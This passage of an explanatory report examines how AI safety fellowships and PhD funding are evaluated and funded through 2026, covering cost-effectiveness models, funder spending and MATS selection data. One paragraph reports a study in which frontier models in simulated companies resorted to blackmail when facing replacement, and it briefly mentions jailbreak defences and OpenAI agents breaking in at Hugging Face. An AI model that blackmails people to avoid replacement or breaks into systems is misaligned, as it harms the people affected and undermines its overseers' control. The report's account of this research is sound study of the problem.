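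A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the course from other influences on the participants. People who apply for a course on AI alignment are more likely than average to end up working on it. The field also grew quickly between 2022 and 2024, and ChatGPT's release during that period gave many people a new reason to join. Some participants probably went on to other training too. Kidd wrote in January 2024 that most MATS applicants came through personal recommendations or the course, so a person who did both programs could be counted as a success by each. BlueDot had 450 applicants, and tracing the 108 it turned down would have given a rough idea of how many enter the field anyway. Admitting borderline applicants at random would have been a better test.

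Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, tried harder to isolate the effect of a program. The camp's organisers paid their firm, Arb Research, $10,000 for the assessment, and the firm's directors had attended the camp, though Holton carried out the investigation independently. In a survey that about a tenth of past participants answered, 17 of 24 people were working on AI safety or had side projects in it. Holton and Yagudin relied instead on looking up 101 participants from three earlier camps. Of these, 21 had published on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp, not counting the camp project. Excluding people who already had research experience in related fields left 8, or 7.9% of the 101.

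The share of people the camp could plausibly take credit for fell from most survey respondents to about one in twelve. Holton and Yagudin settled on 5–10%, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. They did not try to judge how good the researchers were. Nobody had done a comparable assessment of MATS, and theirs prompted Kidd's remark about acceleration over conversion. By that standard, counting converts would undervalue MATS, but acceleration is harder to measure because it requires estimating when each fellow would have reached the same point without the program.

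### Comparing programs by cost

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, took a different approach in 2023 and built a model instead of tracking participants. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a full year's work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability for machine learning on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resistant to inputs designed to fool them). To estimate what a participant contributes, the Center adds up the years of a career and adjusts each one:

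Research years = scientist-equivalence × ability × sum over the career of (time spent on research × relevance of topic × productivity × discount for later work × chance of still working in AI)

Scientist-equivalence is the value of an hour of a person's work relative to an hour of a research scientist's. A program's benefit is the total value of work, measured this way, with the program minus the total without it.

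| Program | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (10 days, high school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer machine learning safety course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One year's funding for a talented research scientist | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
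| Five years' funding for a talented PhD student | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

None of these is a short fellowship like MATS. The closest are the undergraduate stipends, which paid students to do safety research with a supervisor, and they come out nearly ten times better than paying for a PhD.

For the PhD, the Center assumed that the student was ten times as able as an average researcher and that the grant moved them onto a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which together give a factor of 100. It valued a PhD student's work at a tenth of a scientist's and assumed that students are about half as productive as they will be at their peak. Over five years, with later years discounted by about half on average, these assumptions give roughly 12 research years. The full model gives 8.7.

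The calculation counts the PhD student's research only during the degree, but it credits the undergraduates with research they might do for decades after graduating. This is a serious problem for anyone using it to choose between PhDs and short programs. Elsewhere in the model, the Center values someone with a PhD at about two thirds of a scientist. If the grant kept this exceptional student on the same topic for the rest of a career, the years after the degree would be worth up to about 100 more research years, even after heavy discounting. The PhD would then yield around 430 research years per million dollars, more than the stipends. This case is optimistic, because some graduates leave the field and others would have worked on safety anyway, but it shows that the Center's ranking is weak evidence about PhDs as a form of training.

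The Center discounted research by 20% for each year of delay, because early work counts for more in a growing field. It noted that short timelines would be a reason for a higher rate, and considered 30% plausible. At 20%, one year of research now is worth about six years of research done eight years later. At 30%, it is worth about 17. The choice of rate hardly changes the order of the student programs, except for the university group, which ranks first at very high rates and ties for last at very low ones because it includes PhD students who will produce research soon.

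The Center stressed that most of the inputs were quick guesses by its staff and people who ran such programs. One reader asked which numbers came from evidence about the programs and which from the Center's views. Changing the assumed relevance of different research topics within a plausible range could change a result a thousandfold.

Holton used the same units for a rough estimate of AI Safety Camp's value and first got 333 research years per million dollars. Another commenter pointed out that, at a 20% annual discount rate, even an endless career is worth only about five research years, and that the Center valued engineers a tenth as much as scientists. Holton then lowered the estimate to about 75, or half that if new researchers take three years to get started.

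## Funders and AI companies expand short fellowships, 2025 to 2026

Funders increased their spending without waiting for better measurements. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, about six times the 2024 total. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

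Much of this money goes to research organisations and has little to do with training newcomers. The funder's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research is getting more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, is getting $68 million over three. The three grants total about $300 million.

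### Shorter timelines and more money

One of the two reasons Coefficient Giving gave for growing so fast was shorter AI timelines. Its head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking wrote that many experts now think transformative AI may arrive sooner than they had expected, potentially within a few years. The writer's timelines had also shortened, largely because of rapid progress in AI capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write software, frontier labs' revenue growth and the writer's daily use of AI.

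This links timelines to spending far more explicitly than anything Open Philanthropy published about its PhD fellowship. But the writer was uncertain about the projections and thought that "most of our work is worth doing even under long timelines". If that is right, shorter timelines mainly affect how fast the funder spends, and it would have supported many of the same projects anyway. The argument against PhDs depends much more on short timelines, because it fails if there is plenty of time left. The announcement also does not compare PhDs with short fellowships.

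The second reason was that Coefficient Giving expects other philanthropists to begin giving large sums in the fields where it works, though it does not know how much or when. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so it thinks money they receive now is worth more than money that arrives in two years. It hopes that growing the field early will mean there are organisations able to use the new money well.

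That reasoning would hold even if transformative AI were thirty years away. Coefficient Giving is also significantly increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare, where AI forecasts matter much less. Some of the growth in AI safety funding would therefore probably have happened even if AI timelines had not changed.

Claire Zabel, a longtime Coefficient Giving staff member, started a team there in 2025 to work out what the funder should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. Its other AI teams each cover a theme, such as technical safety, and plan for a range of timelines. Coefficient Giving has therefore divided its staff roughly as a funder would if it took short timelines seriously but did not want to plan only for them. It did not give the team's budget, so it is hard to tell how much weight it gives to short timelines.

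### How much reaches short fellowships

Coefficient Giving's totals do not separate short fellowships from other field-building, so their share can only be estimated from individual grants. In 2025 Open Philanthropy gave $2,344,072 to ERA in Cambridge for its AI fellowships. It also gave MATS $2,321,550 for the research of its winter 2024–25 cohort. Good Ventures lists $1,686,290 for the PIBBSS summer fellowship, $350,000 for one at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and $244,728 for one at the University of Chicago.

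These five grants add up to about $6.9 million, or 2% of the $351 million. The real share was higher, because the MATS grant covered only research expenses and there were probably other fellowship grants that year. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) records another $2,381,609 for two MATS programs the year before. Introductory courses received much more. BlueDot Impact alone received $25.6 million in June 2025, nearly four times the total of the five fellowship grants.

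When Kidd was raising money for the 2026 MATS programs, each additional fellow cost $40,800. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring and training in the field, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. If each cost as much as an additional MATS fellow, the total would be roughly $82 million to $102 million, or 8–10% of $1 billion.

Coefficient Giving probably spends a smaller share of its own money on fellowships than that, because AI companies pay for their fellows and many programs are cheaper to run than MATS. Extensions raise the share, since the $40,800 probably covers only the main program. Either way, fellowships can train most of the field's newcomers with a small part of its money.

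PhD fellowships probably did not become unaffordable. The Open Phil AI Fellowship cost an average of $1.7 million a year, less than 0.2% of the 2026 total. Coefficient Giving could bring it back without noticeable cuts elsewhere, if it wanted to and had someone to run it.

### University groups go to Kairos

Staff time was still scarce, which affected small grants most. In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its program for funding university groups and handed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos, a nonprofit founded in mid-2024. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced the replacement program, which combines money for student organisers with mentoring. Kairos planned to fund groups at similar levels and apply a similar standard.

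Open Philanthropy said it handed its student group program to Kairos because it preferred to move small grants programs elsewhere when it could, and because Kairos would give organisers more active support. It wrote that its opinion of the groups' value had not changed. It did not cite shorter AI timelines as a reason, although student groups are one of the slowest ways to produce researchers, since many members are years from graduating.

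Coefficient Giving's later spending fits that explanation. In 2026 it gave Kairos $50 million for two years, according to Kairos (2026). The money pays for student groups, SPAR (the part-time mentoring program that began at Berkeley), workshops and an incubator for new organisations. Kairos had grown its student program from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100, and its staff from three people in January to 12.

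When Kairos started, it estimated that its most promising participants would take one to three years to have an impact, and it considered redirecting much of its work because that might be too late. It now estimates five to nine months. It thinks the delay has shortened mainly because participants feel more urgency, and some have dropped out of university or left well-paid jobs to work on AI safety.

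The new estimate removes much of the objection to early-career programs under short timelines, but it is fairly weak evidence. It covers only the people Kairos considers most promising, roughly the top tenth of SPAR participants and the top 30% of student organisers, and Kairos concedes that this group is hard to define. Also, people who leave university for safety jobs start contributing sooner partly because they skip some of their training, so Gleave's concern about research leads applies most to them.

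A single $50 million grant is also much easier to manage than many small ones. At the old average of $212,000, the same money would pay for about 236 PhD fellowships, each with an application to read. This is a good explanation for why a funder short of staff prefers to give money to intermediaries, but not for why the intermediaries should run short programs, since Coefficient Giving could instead give a university $50 million and let it choose the PhD students.

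### The request for proposals that closed

In a May 2026 hiring announcement, Coefficient Giving wrote that "as our AI timelines shorten" it had moved staff towards creating new organisations, which involves identifying what the field lacks, finding a founder and helping them start. It had closed a request for proposals to free up those staff.

This was evidently the request for work on AI governance, which closed on January 25, 2026. Coefficient Giving explained in its *Request for Proposals* that it wanted to spend more staff time finding and filling critical gaps itself. It had hoped to accept applications indefinitely when the program opened.

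PhD students lost little when the request closed, because individuals who wanted money for graduate study had to apply to the career development program. The request covered research projects, preferably at an established institution such as a think tank or an academic lab, and training programs, including fellowships. A first grant would typically be $200,000 to $2 million a year. The closure, the most explicit case of a funding source ending because of shorter timelines, therefore hurt organisations that run short fellowships, along with academic researchers.

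They could still apply to a separate Coefficient Giving program for capacity building, which means spending that adds people and organisations to the field. UC Santa Cruz advertised the program to its researchers in *Open call*, with grants averaging about $300,000 and applications open until further notice.

Creating organisations takes much more staff time per dollar than answering applications, but Coefficient Giving chose to do it because many important gaps had drawn no good applications and it did not expect to have time to wait for them. It wanted to hire enough people to do both. It estimated that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. When it hired one fewer, the money usually went unspent for another year. It had to extend the application deadline for the job because too few people applied.

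One commenter found this hard to believe and named five organisations, including MATS, that could each use another $10 million. A Coefficient Giving staff member replied that some good organisations were waiting for a review, and that others could spend more money usefully but not well enough to meet the funder's standard. Some also wanted other funding sources to avoid depending on one funder. The reply did not discuss MATS individually, but it shows that a program can be short of money for reasons other than its quality or the funder's budget.

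Coefficient Giving has also begun using short fellowships to train its own staff. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a stream in which fellows work as junior grantmakers on a team that made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. The fellows help lead grant investigations and develop plans for new organisations.

### Fellowships at AI companies

The number of fellows at AI companies grew quickly over the same period. Anthropic reports that more than 200 fellows had taken part in its program by the autumn of 2026. That is about five times as many as Open Philanthropy's PhD program supported in five years. Over 65% of Anthropic's fellows had published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of those from past cohorts had joined the company full-time to work on AI safety.

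Anthropic's fellows have produced some well-known results. In one project, they placed 16 frontier models in simulated companies with the ability to send emails and read sensitive information. Models from several labs resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced being replaced or had conflicting goals. Another project found that a model can pass on its traits through unrelated data. A model made to prefer owls generated number sequences, and a second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. This happened only when both models were built from the same base model.

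Fellows' work has also been directly useful to Anthropic. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) after seeing only a handful of examples, and the company made it a key part of the protections on its models.

Anthropic does not require applicants to its fellowship to have a PhD, publications or machine learning experience, and says it cares much more about whether they can carry out research. People with doctorates can also apply, so fellows may already have research training. Fellows work on projects that Anthropic researchers pitch, which probably gets them to results quickly but gives them less practice at choosing a problem.

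At the mid-2026 rate, a four-month Anthropic fellowship pays about $65,000. Computing costs another $15,000 a month, bringing the total to about $125,000, excluding staff time. That is about three times the cost of an additional MATS fellow and nearly 60% of what Open Philanthropy spent on the average PhD fellow.

Anthropic can justify that cost on the basis of hiring alone, without any particular forecast about AI. The fellowship gives it four months to see how fellows work before it offers any of them a job, and it hires more than a third of them. In its call for applications, Anthropic describes the program as a way to investigate its highest-priority research questions and does not mention timelines. If its researchers expect transformative AI soon, as many in the industry do, that may have affected how fast the program grew.

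People disagree about whether a fellowship has succeeded when a fellow joins an AI company's safety staff. Anthropic sees this as its program working as intended, but the Future of Life Institute asks its own PhD fellows to give up half their pay if they make the same move.

OpenAI announced its fellowship as a pilot on April 6, 2026. Its priorities include safety evaluations, oversight of AI agents, privacy and severe misuse. OpenAI invited social scientists and security specialists to apply, as well as computer scientists. Fellows can work remotely or from an office in Berkeley. Applications closed on May 3 and the program ends in February 2027, so there are no results yet. OpenAI did not announce how many fellows it would take.

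The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) points out that OpenAI announced the program hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation reporting that the company had dissolved two teams working on long-term safety. The investigation is unlikely to have prompted the fellowship, since a program with fixed dates and a partner organisation must have taken longer than a few hours to plan, but wider criticism of the company's safety record could have.

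| Program | Length | Pay | Computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month, plus housing and meals | $8,000 a month |
| Astra, 2026 | 5 months | $8,400 a month | about $15,000 a month for empirical research |
| Anthropic, mid-2026 | 4 months | $3,850 a week | about $15,000 a month |
| OpenAI, 2026–27 | nearly 5 months | a monthly stipend, amount not announced | credits for its models and other support |

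The company programs also depend on a nonprofit, Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that runs its own Astra Fellowship and works with Anthropic and OpenAI on theirs. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, 13 of the 34 strategy and governance mentors in its 2026 program worked at Coefficient Giving, including Zabel and Asya Bergal, who once ran the call for PhD fellows. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation programmatic activities and operating expenses* records $16.75 million for the centre, partly for residencies and fellowships.

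Anthropic pays its fellows but relies on a centre that a philanthropic funder helped to build, so the growth of industry research is hard to separate from the growth of philanthropic funding. Astra also contributed to the debate over AI timelines. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean first worked with Daniel Kokotajlo in the program, where they began the scenario that became *AI 2027*.

### MATS and the 2026 fellows

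MATS ran two 10-week programs in 2025 and moved to three a year in 2026 to increase its capacity. Its summer 2026 cohort was its largest to date, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. It added its first autumn cohort, from September 28 to December 4, 2026. By August 2026 it had trained more than 527 researchers since 2021, and MATS's *Recruiting Lead* (2026) describes plans to double its staff by filling more than 40 jobs within a year.

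MATS's summer cohort grew by only 22%, from 98 fellows the year before, while Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety nearly tripled. Most of the growth at MATS came from the extra program. Mentors increased much faster than fellows, and the number of fellows per mentor fell from four in the summer of 2023 to 1.7 in the summer of 2025 and 1.2 in 2026. These ratios don't measure how much attention each fellow got, because a mentor who helps with one project counts the same as one who supervises several people. But they suggest that recruiting mentors was less of an obstacle for MATS than in 2022.

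MATS has lengthened its training even as AI timelines have shortened. Its research phase lasted eight weeks in 2023 and 10 weeks in 2025. MATS's *Autumn 2026* also lists 10 weeks, and the cohort starting in January 2027 will get 12. The extension grew from four months in 2023 to between six and 12 months, and MATS accepted about 80% of the fellows who applied for it in recent cohorts. Kidd also wanted to start a residency of one to two years for senior researchers. Anthropic, however, shortened its fellowship from six months to four.

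The autumn MATS program added a track for founders and people who build up the field, and another on biosecurity. Kairos had argued in April that the largest gap in AI safety had shifted from researchers to generalists, people who can run organisations, events and programs, and it cites the MATS track as part of a wider shift. Pay has also risen, from $5,000 a month in the autumn to $6,400 for the winter.

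MATS accounts for a small part of the estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people finishing research fellowships in 2026. That estimate exceeds the 1,772 people who received American computer science doctorates in 2024. A doctorate involves much more training than a fellowship, and few of those doctorates were about AI safety, but the comparison gives some idea of how quickly short programs can add people.

The estimate may also include part-time programs. SPAR expects to accept well over 500 people in its latest round. It is unclear whether *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts them, but if it does, they could make up a large part of the total. Some people also do more than one program in a year. For these reasons, the number of new full-time researchers will be smaller than the number of fellows.

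Many of the fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to the same review, which relies on its author's own research, then unpublished. SPAR, which is easier to enter, received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, so 500 places would mean accepting about 8%. Many of its new applicants said recent events had prompted their interest, such as the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model or the break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

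The share of people who get into the field can be much higher than any one program's acceptance rate, because people apply to several programs at once and try again when they are rejected. MATS routinely accepts candidates who have applied many times before. If 1,000 people each applied to the same 10 programs and each program took 30, every program would have an acceptance rate of 3%, but up to 30% of the applicants would get a place somewhere.

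Many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found this at several of the 15 to 20 policy and governance programs it identified, and suggests that applicants may not have met the basic requirements. Organisers may also be bad at recognising good applicants. Even the best ways of assessing candidates are only moderately good at predicting job performance, and staff who receive thousands of applications can't spend long on each.

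More money alone would not fill those places. A funder that wants more researchers quickly would do better to pay for more careful selection, or for programs to share information about strong candidates they turned down. Kairos is building a database for sharing that information.

### PhD funding and other academic programs

The Future of Life Institute has paused what was the best-known PhD fellowship still dedicated to AI safety, and its *Fellowships* gives no date for ending the pause. The last application deadlines were November 21, 2025, for PhD applicants and January 5, 2026, for postdoctoral applicants. The pause also covers a separate PhD fellowship on AI governance in the US and China.

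The institute did not give timelines as a reason for stopping its PhD awards, or criticise the results. It said it was immensely proud of what its fellows had done. The same page still includes an older argument that safety research may take decades, so it is prudent to start now. The institute would probably have revised that sentence if it had stopped the awards because it expected transformative AI within a few years, although organisations often leave old text on their websites.

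Few students will lose funding because of the pause. The institute funded two or three new technical PhD fellows a year, so several years of its awards would total less than a tenth of one MATS summer cohort. The loss may matter more to students who were counting on an award, and to anyone who saw the awards as evidence that a safety PhD was a respectable choice.

Coefficient Giving also approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, to start the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation. The institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the Bay Area for a semester to work with frontier AI engineers and researchers (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety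 institute*).

This is another short program, but its participants already have PhDs and years of research experience. It avoids the main weakness of fellowships for newcomers, who have to learn from scratch how to choose a research problem. Professors still have to learn which problems matter for AI safety, and a semester may be enough to get a good start on that. Those who return to their departments could also supervise doctoral students on the subject, so the institute could lead to new PhDs in the field some years from now.

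Some older forms of academic support continue, including the Cooperative AI Foundation's PhD fellowship and Coefficient Giving's career development program. Open Philanthropy lists a 2025 grant to the University of Texas at Austin for research on AI safety and computational complexity (the study of how hard problems are for computers to solve). Some of that money may go to doctoral students.

Safety funders never paid for most PhDs, so a student who wants to write a thesis on AI safety mostly needs a supervisor who will accept the topic. The number of students writing such theses could have risen since 2022 even as the fellowships meant for them closed.

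## What is known about the quality of fellows by 2026

While funders were expanding the short programs, several people tried to find out how good the fellows were. Most of their figures cover whether fellows stay in AI safety, what they publish, what their mentors think of them, or whether they get hired. A program can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

The easiest measure of quality to check is whether fellows stay in the field, which is often visible on a LinkedIn profile, but a mediocre researcher who stays counts the same as an excellent one. The result also depends on which jobs are classed as AI safety.

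Outsiders can read and judge publications. But counting them doesn't measure their quality, and it undervalues fellows who advise governments or start organisations. A count also gives every co-author the same credit, including a fellow who carried out the mentor's idea. Papers take time to produce, so recent fellows look worse than earlier ones.

Mentors can see how someone works, which a paper doesn't show. But they chose the fellows themselves, and after 10 or 12 weeks they can't know how the fellows' careers will turn out.

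Being hired is a tougher test, because employers bear the consequences of a bad hire. But it depends on vacancies as well as ability, and frontier labs give their own engineers many of the jobs that turn safety research into working products, according to *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*. Hiring rates also leave out fellows who go on to a PhD. Anthropic, which hires over a third of its fellows, reports that it has helped many more get safety jobs elsewhere, but it gives no number.

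A good research lead would probably do well on all four measures, but so would a capable contributor who carries out other people's ideas. The case for PhDs is mostly that they produce leads, so none of these figures is direct evidence for or against it.

### Where former fellows work

Christopher Clay compiled the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programs. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) calls this the largest alumni dataset in the field. The biggest groups came from MATS (218 people), the governance program GovAI (118) and ERA (84). Clay estimated that about 80% of alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits.

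Clay warned that this was only a rough guide. AI tools extracted the information, and Clay judged by eye, without a formal definition, whether each person's job counted as AI safety. When a reader asked how many worked at frontier labs, Clay estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, excluding anyone explicitly on a safety team, so the total share at frontier labs must be higher. The estimate doesn't show how many of the 30 were making AI more capable.

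Clay's data cover only alumni who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and Clay estimated that these were between a third and a half of the total. If they were half, the true share working in AI safety could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, and if they were a third, from 27% to 93%. The extremes are unlikely. The real figure is probably below 80%, because people who have left the field have less reason to list a fellowship in it. Some well-established researchers may also leave theirs out, perhaps to avoid unwanted messages.

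MATS has reported a similar share for its own alumni, about 80%, and Clay found the match somewhat reassuring. But in another announcement, MATS applied its figure only to people who finished before 2025, which leaves out some of its largest cohorts. Thomas-Walters's review found that LASR Labs, a research program, claimed 90% only in its recruitment posts, and that the Talos Network claimed 70% (58 of 83 people) only in an appeal for donations. Only two of the 17 programs in the review published the response rate for the survey behind their claims. These percentages can't be used to rank the programs.

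Clay's data are more useful for counting repeat fellowships, since that requires no judgement about jobs. At least 139 of the 647 people (21.5%) had done another fellowship. Of these, 80 had done one before the fellowship Clay was looking at and 72 had done one after it, including 13 who had done both. At ERA, 20% went on to another fellowship, compared with 7% at MATS. Clay suspected that people leave less competitive programs off their profiles, which would make the true numbers higher.

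More than one program can therefore claim the same success, and some people train for longer than a single program lasts. Clay thought attending multiple programs was inefficient, but several readers disagreed, and one compared it to students doing several internships before graduating.

### Choosing about 120 people from 2,200

The most detailed data on how fellows perform come from MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's selection process generated on May 10, 2026. Its 31 short reports cover applications, mentors' ratings, research plans, alumni publications and an alumni survey for five cohorts, from the sixth (summer 2024) to the tenth (summer 2026). Its purpose was to improve selection for the autumn program.

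The unnamed analysts used data with applicants' names removed. They estimated the uncertainty of many results by resampling the data 2,000 times and checking how much the results varied. They did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, so some findings are probably flukes, but they gave most weight to results that recurred across cohorts.

Several of the analysis's written summaries contradict its tables, which are more reliable than the text. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* also gives a sample of 37 for a calculation that another report bases on 57. References to a "project memory" suggest that an AI system did some of the work.

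MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers for the summer of 2026.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached review by individual streams | 804 | 36% |
| Got a work test, interview or ranking from at least one stream | 519 | 24% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 9% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 6% |

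Streams had much more say in selecting earlier cohorts. In 2026 a language model first removed people who clearly fell short. For empirical research, the largest track, a language model then scored the remaining applicants on research skills (50% of the total), technical skills (35%) and soft skills (15%). Experience less relevant to an applicant's chosen streams earned less credit. Roughly the top 600 in this track reached the streams, which set their own tests and ranked the people they wanted. The 63 ranked applicants who got no offer went on a waitlist.

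The share of applicants at doctoral level rose at MATS, the largest short fellowship, while such programs were supposedly replacing PhDs. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, published by MATS, gives the share as 20% for summer 2024 and 28% for winter 2025–26, although the accompanying text describes a trend towards fewer credentials. The figures for summer 2026 add up to only 75%, so they are probably incomplete.

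### What applications predict

If a PhD makes people better researchers, mentors might rate fellows with more education more highly. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* calculated R², the share of the variation in mentors' ratings that education, a coding test and the amount of experience on each applicant's CV could together account for. For two of the three cohorts, it also included reviewers' scores for research independence, publications, technical ability and motivation.

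| Cohort | Fellows | R² | R² adjusted for the number of predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 57 | 0.08 | about 0 |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 67 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 9 (winter 2025–26) | 55 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

The last column isn't in the MATS analysis. It is a standard correction for the fact that any added predictor, even a random number, raises R² a little:

Adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) ÷ (n − k − 1)

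Here n is the number of fellows and k is the number of predictors. The figures assume five predictors for cohort 7 and nine for the others, counting each of three levels of experience on the CV as a separate predictor. The correction makes a large difference in groups this small. The written summary puts R² below 25% in every cohort, which is true of the adjusted figures but not of the unadjusted figures for two cohorts.

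MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* gives a second estimate from slightly different samples. The reviewers' four scores alone accounted for 16% of the variation in ratings in cohort 8 and 18% in cohort 9. The experience on CVs, as sorted by a language model, accounted for about 5% and 6%.

Most of the variation in fellows' ratings therefore came from factors outside their applications. Some probably came from the project, how well the fellow and mentor got on, and how strictly the mentor graded. No single application item, including education, strongly predicted ratings in all three cohorts.

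In MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, a randomly chosen successful applicant had a 70–78% chance of having scored higher on the coding test than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, where a useless test would give 50%. Yet among those admitted, the correlation between test scores and mentors' ratings was −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02 in the three cohorts, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. The analysts recommended giving the test less weight or dropping it.

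### Why selection hides the value of a degree

MATS could rate only the people it admitted, and it admitted them because they looked strong. These results therefore do not show that coding skill and a PhD make no difference.

It is harder to see what MATS's 2026 composite score predicts among applicants who all did well on it, because their scores differ little. In MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, an empirical applicant whom a stream ranked had an 82% chance of having a higher score than one whom no stream ranked. Among applicants who had already reached the streams, the chance fell to 68%. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compared the score with results on a five-hour engineering test for a stream that Anthropic and OpenAI ran together. Only 87 people completed the test, all of whom had passed several rounds of selection, and the correlation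 was 0.05.

Statisticians have a formula for estimating what a correlation would have been without the selection:

R = r × u ÷ √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

In this formula, r is the correlation among the people admitted, and u is the spread of the predictor among all applicants divided by its spread among those admitted. If education varied half as much among fellows as among applicants, and its correlation with mentors' ratings was 0.2 among fellows, the correlation among all applicants would be about 0.38. The formula assumes that the program selected people on education alone, so it is only a rough guide here.

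The formula can't turn a correlation of zero into a positive one, so it doesn't explain the coding test. A better explanation is that applicants can make up for a weakness in one area with strength in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a PhD adds 3 points of research skill and a program admits applicants with at least 12. Someone with a PhD gets in with 9 points from other sources, while someone without one needs 12. Mentors would rate the two fellows similarly, even though the first would have 3 fewer points without the PhD.

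The coding results fit this pattern. MATS used the coding test in selecting all three cohorts, so applicants with low scores probably needed other strengths to get in. In cohort 8, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for their knowledge of AI safety and their commitment to its goals (both correlations were −0.33). These correlations probably reflect how fellows were selected, since learning to code is unlikely to make people less interested in AI safety.

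Similar ratings for fellows with and without PhDs would mainly suggest that MATS held both groups to the same standard. They would not show how many of the fellows with PhDs would have fallen below that standard without the degree.

### What mentors' ratings measure

From the summer of 2024 to the winter of 2025–26, mentors rated fellows' skill in their field, ability to do research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its goals. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* averages the four ratings.

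| Cohort | Fellows rated | Average out of 10 | Share averaging 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (summer 2024) | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| 9 (winter 2025–26) | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

The analysts' description of the ratings as remarkably stable fits the averages, but the share of fellows with high ratings varied more than the 25–35% range in their summary. Cohort 9, the first with some central review of applications, did best on both measures, though its lead was small and each cohort had different mentors.

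These figures are relevant to a public argument about whether MATS fellows have been getting better or worse. One critic thought the quality of the typical fellow had obviously fallen for several cohorts, and that half of them could no longer explain why AI might threaten human existence. Someone speaking for MATS disagreed, saying that technical ability had consistently increased and citing mentors' ratings among other evidence. The program's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025.

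Mentors' ratings don't establish whether the quality of fellows changed. They rose and fell between 2024 and 2026, with no consistent increase and no sign of a decline. Mentors probably also judge fellows against what they have come to expect, so fellows could improve a great deal without the average rating changing.

The two sides were partly talking about different skills. The MATS representative agreed that more mentors now cared mainly about whether fellows could carry out research, usually in machine learning, and less about their grasp of strategy. The critic thought this suited organisations that wanted to hire staff for existing projects but did little to produce people who could lead. A mentor who looked at the posters from a recent cohort found most of the projects fairly shallow. They thought deep scientific work was hard to finish in three months, and that fellows' careers benefit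 most from results that are easy to show other people. This is a serious concern about short programs, but one person's view of a poster session is weak evidence.

Mentors rated fellows on four separate skills, but the ratings seem to reflect one overall impression. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of ratings that captures the most variation between people. The best combination captured between 60% and 69% of the variation in each cohort, compared with about 25% if the ratings had been unrelated, and all four ratings contributed almost equally to it.

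The analysts called this a halo effect, meaning that a mentor who likes a fellow's work rates everything about them highly. But the best fellows may really be better at most things. Either way, the ratings are of little use for telling whether a fellow is strong in one area and weak in another. None of the four covers research taste, which MATS asked mentors about in 2023 and which matters most in the debate over research leads.

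Reviewers also graded the research plan that each fellow wrote during the program. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that these grades correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings, at 0.23 in cohort 7, 0.11 in cohort 8 and 0.06 in cohort 9. The grades also had almost no correlation with whether a fellow later published (−0.03 to 0.08). Reviewers and mentors evidently disagreed about who was doing well, or were judging different things.

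### Publications by cohort

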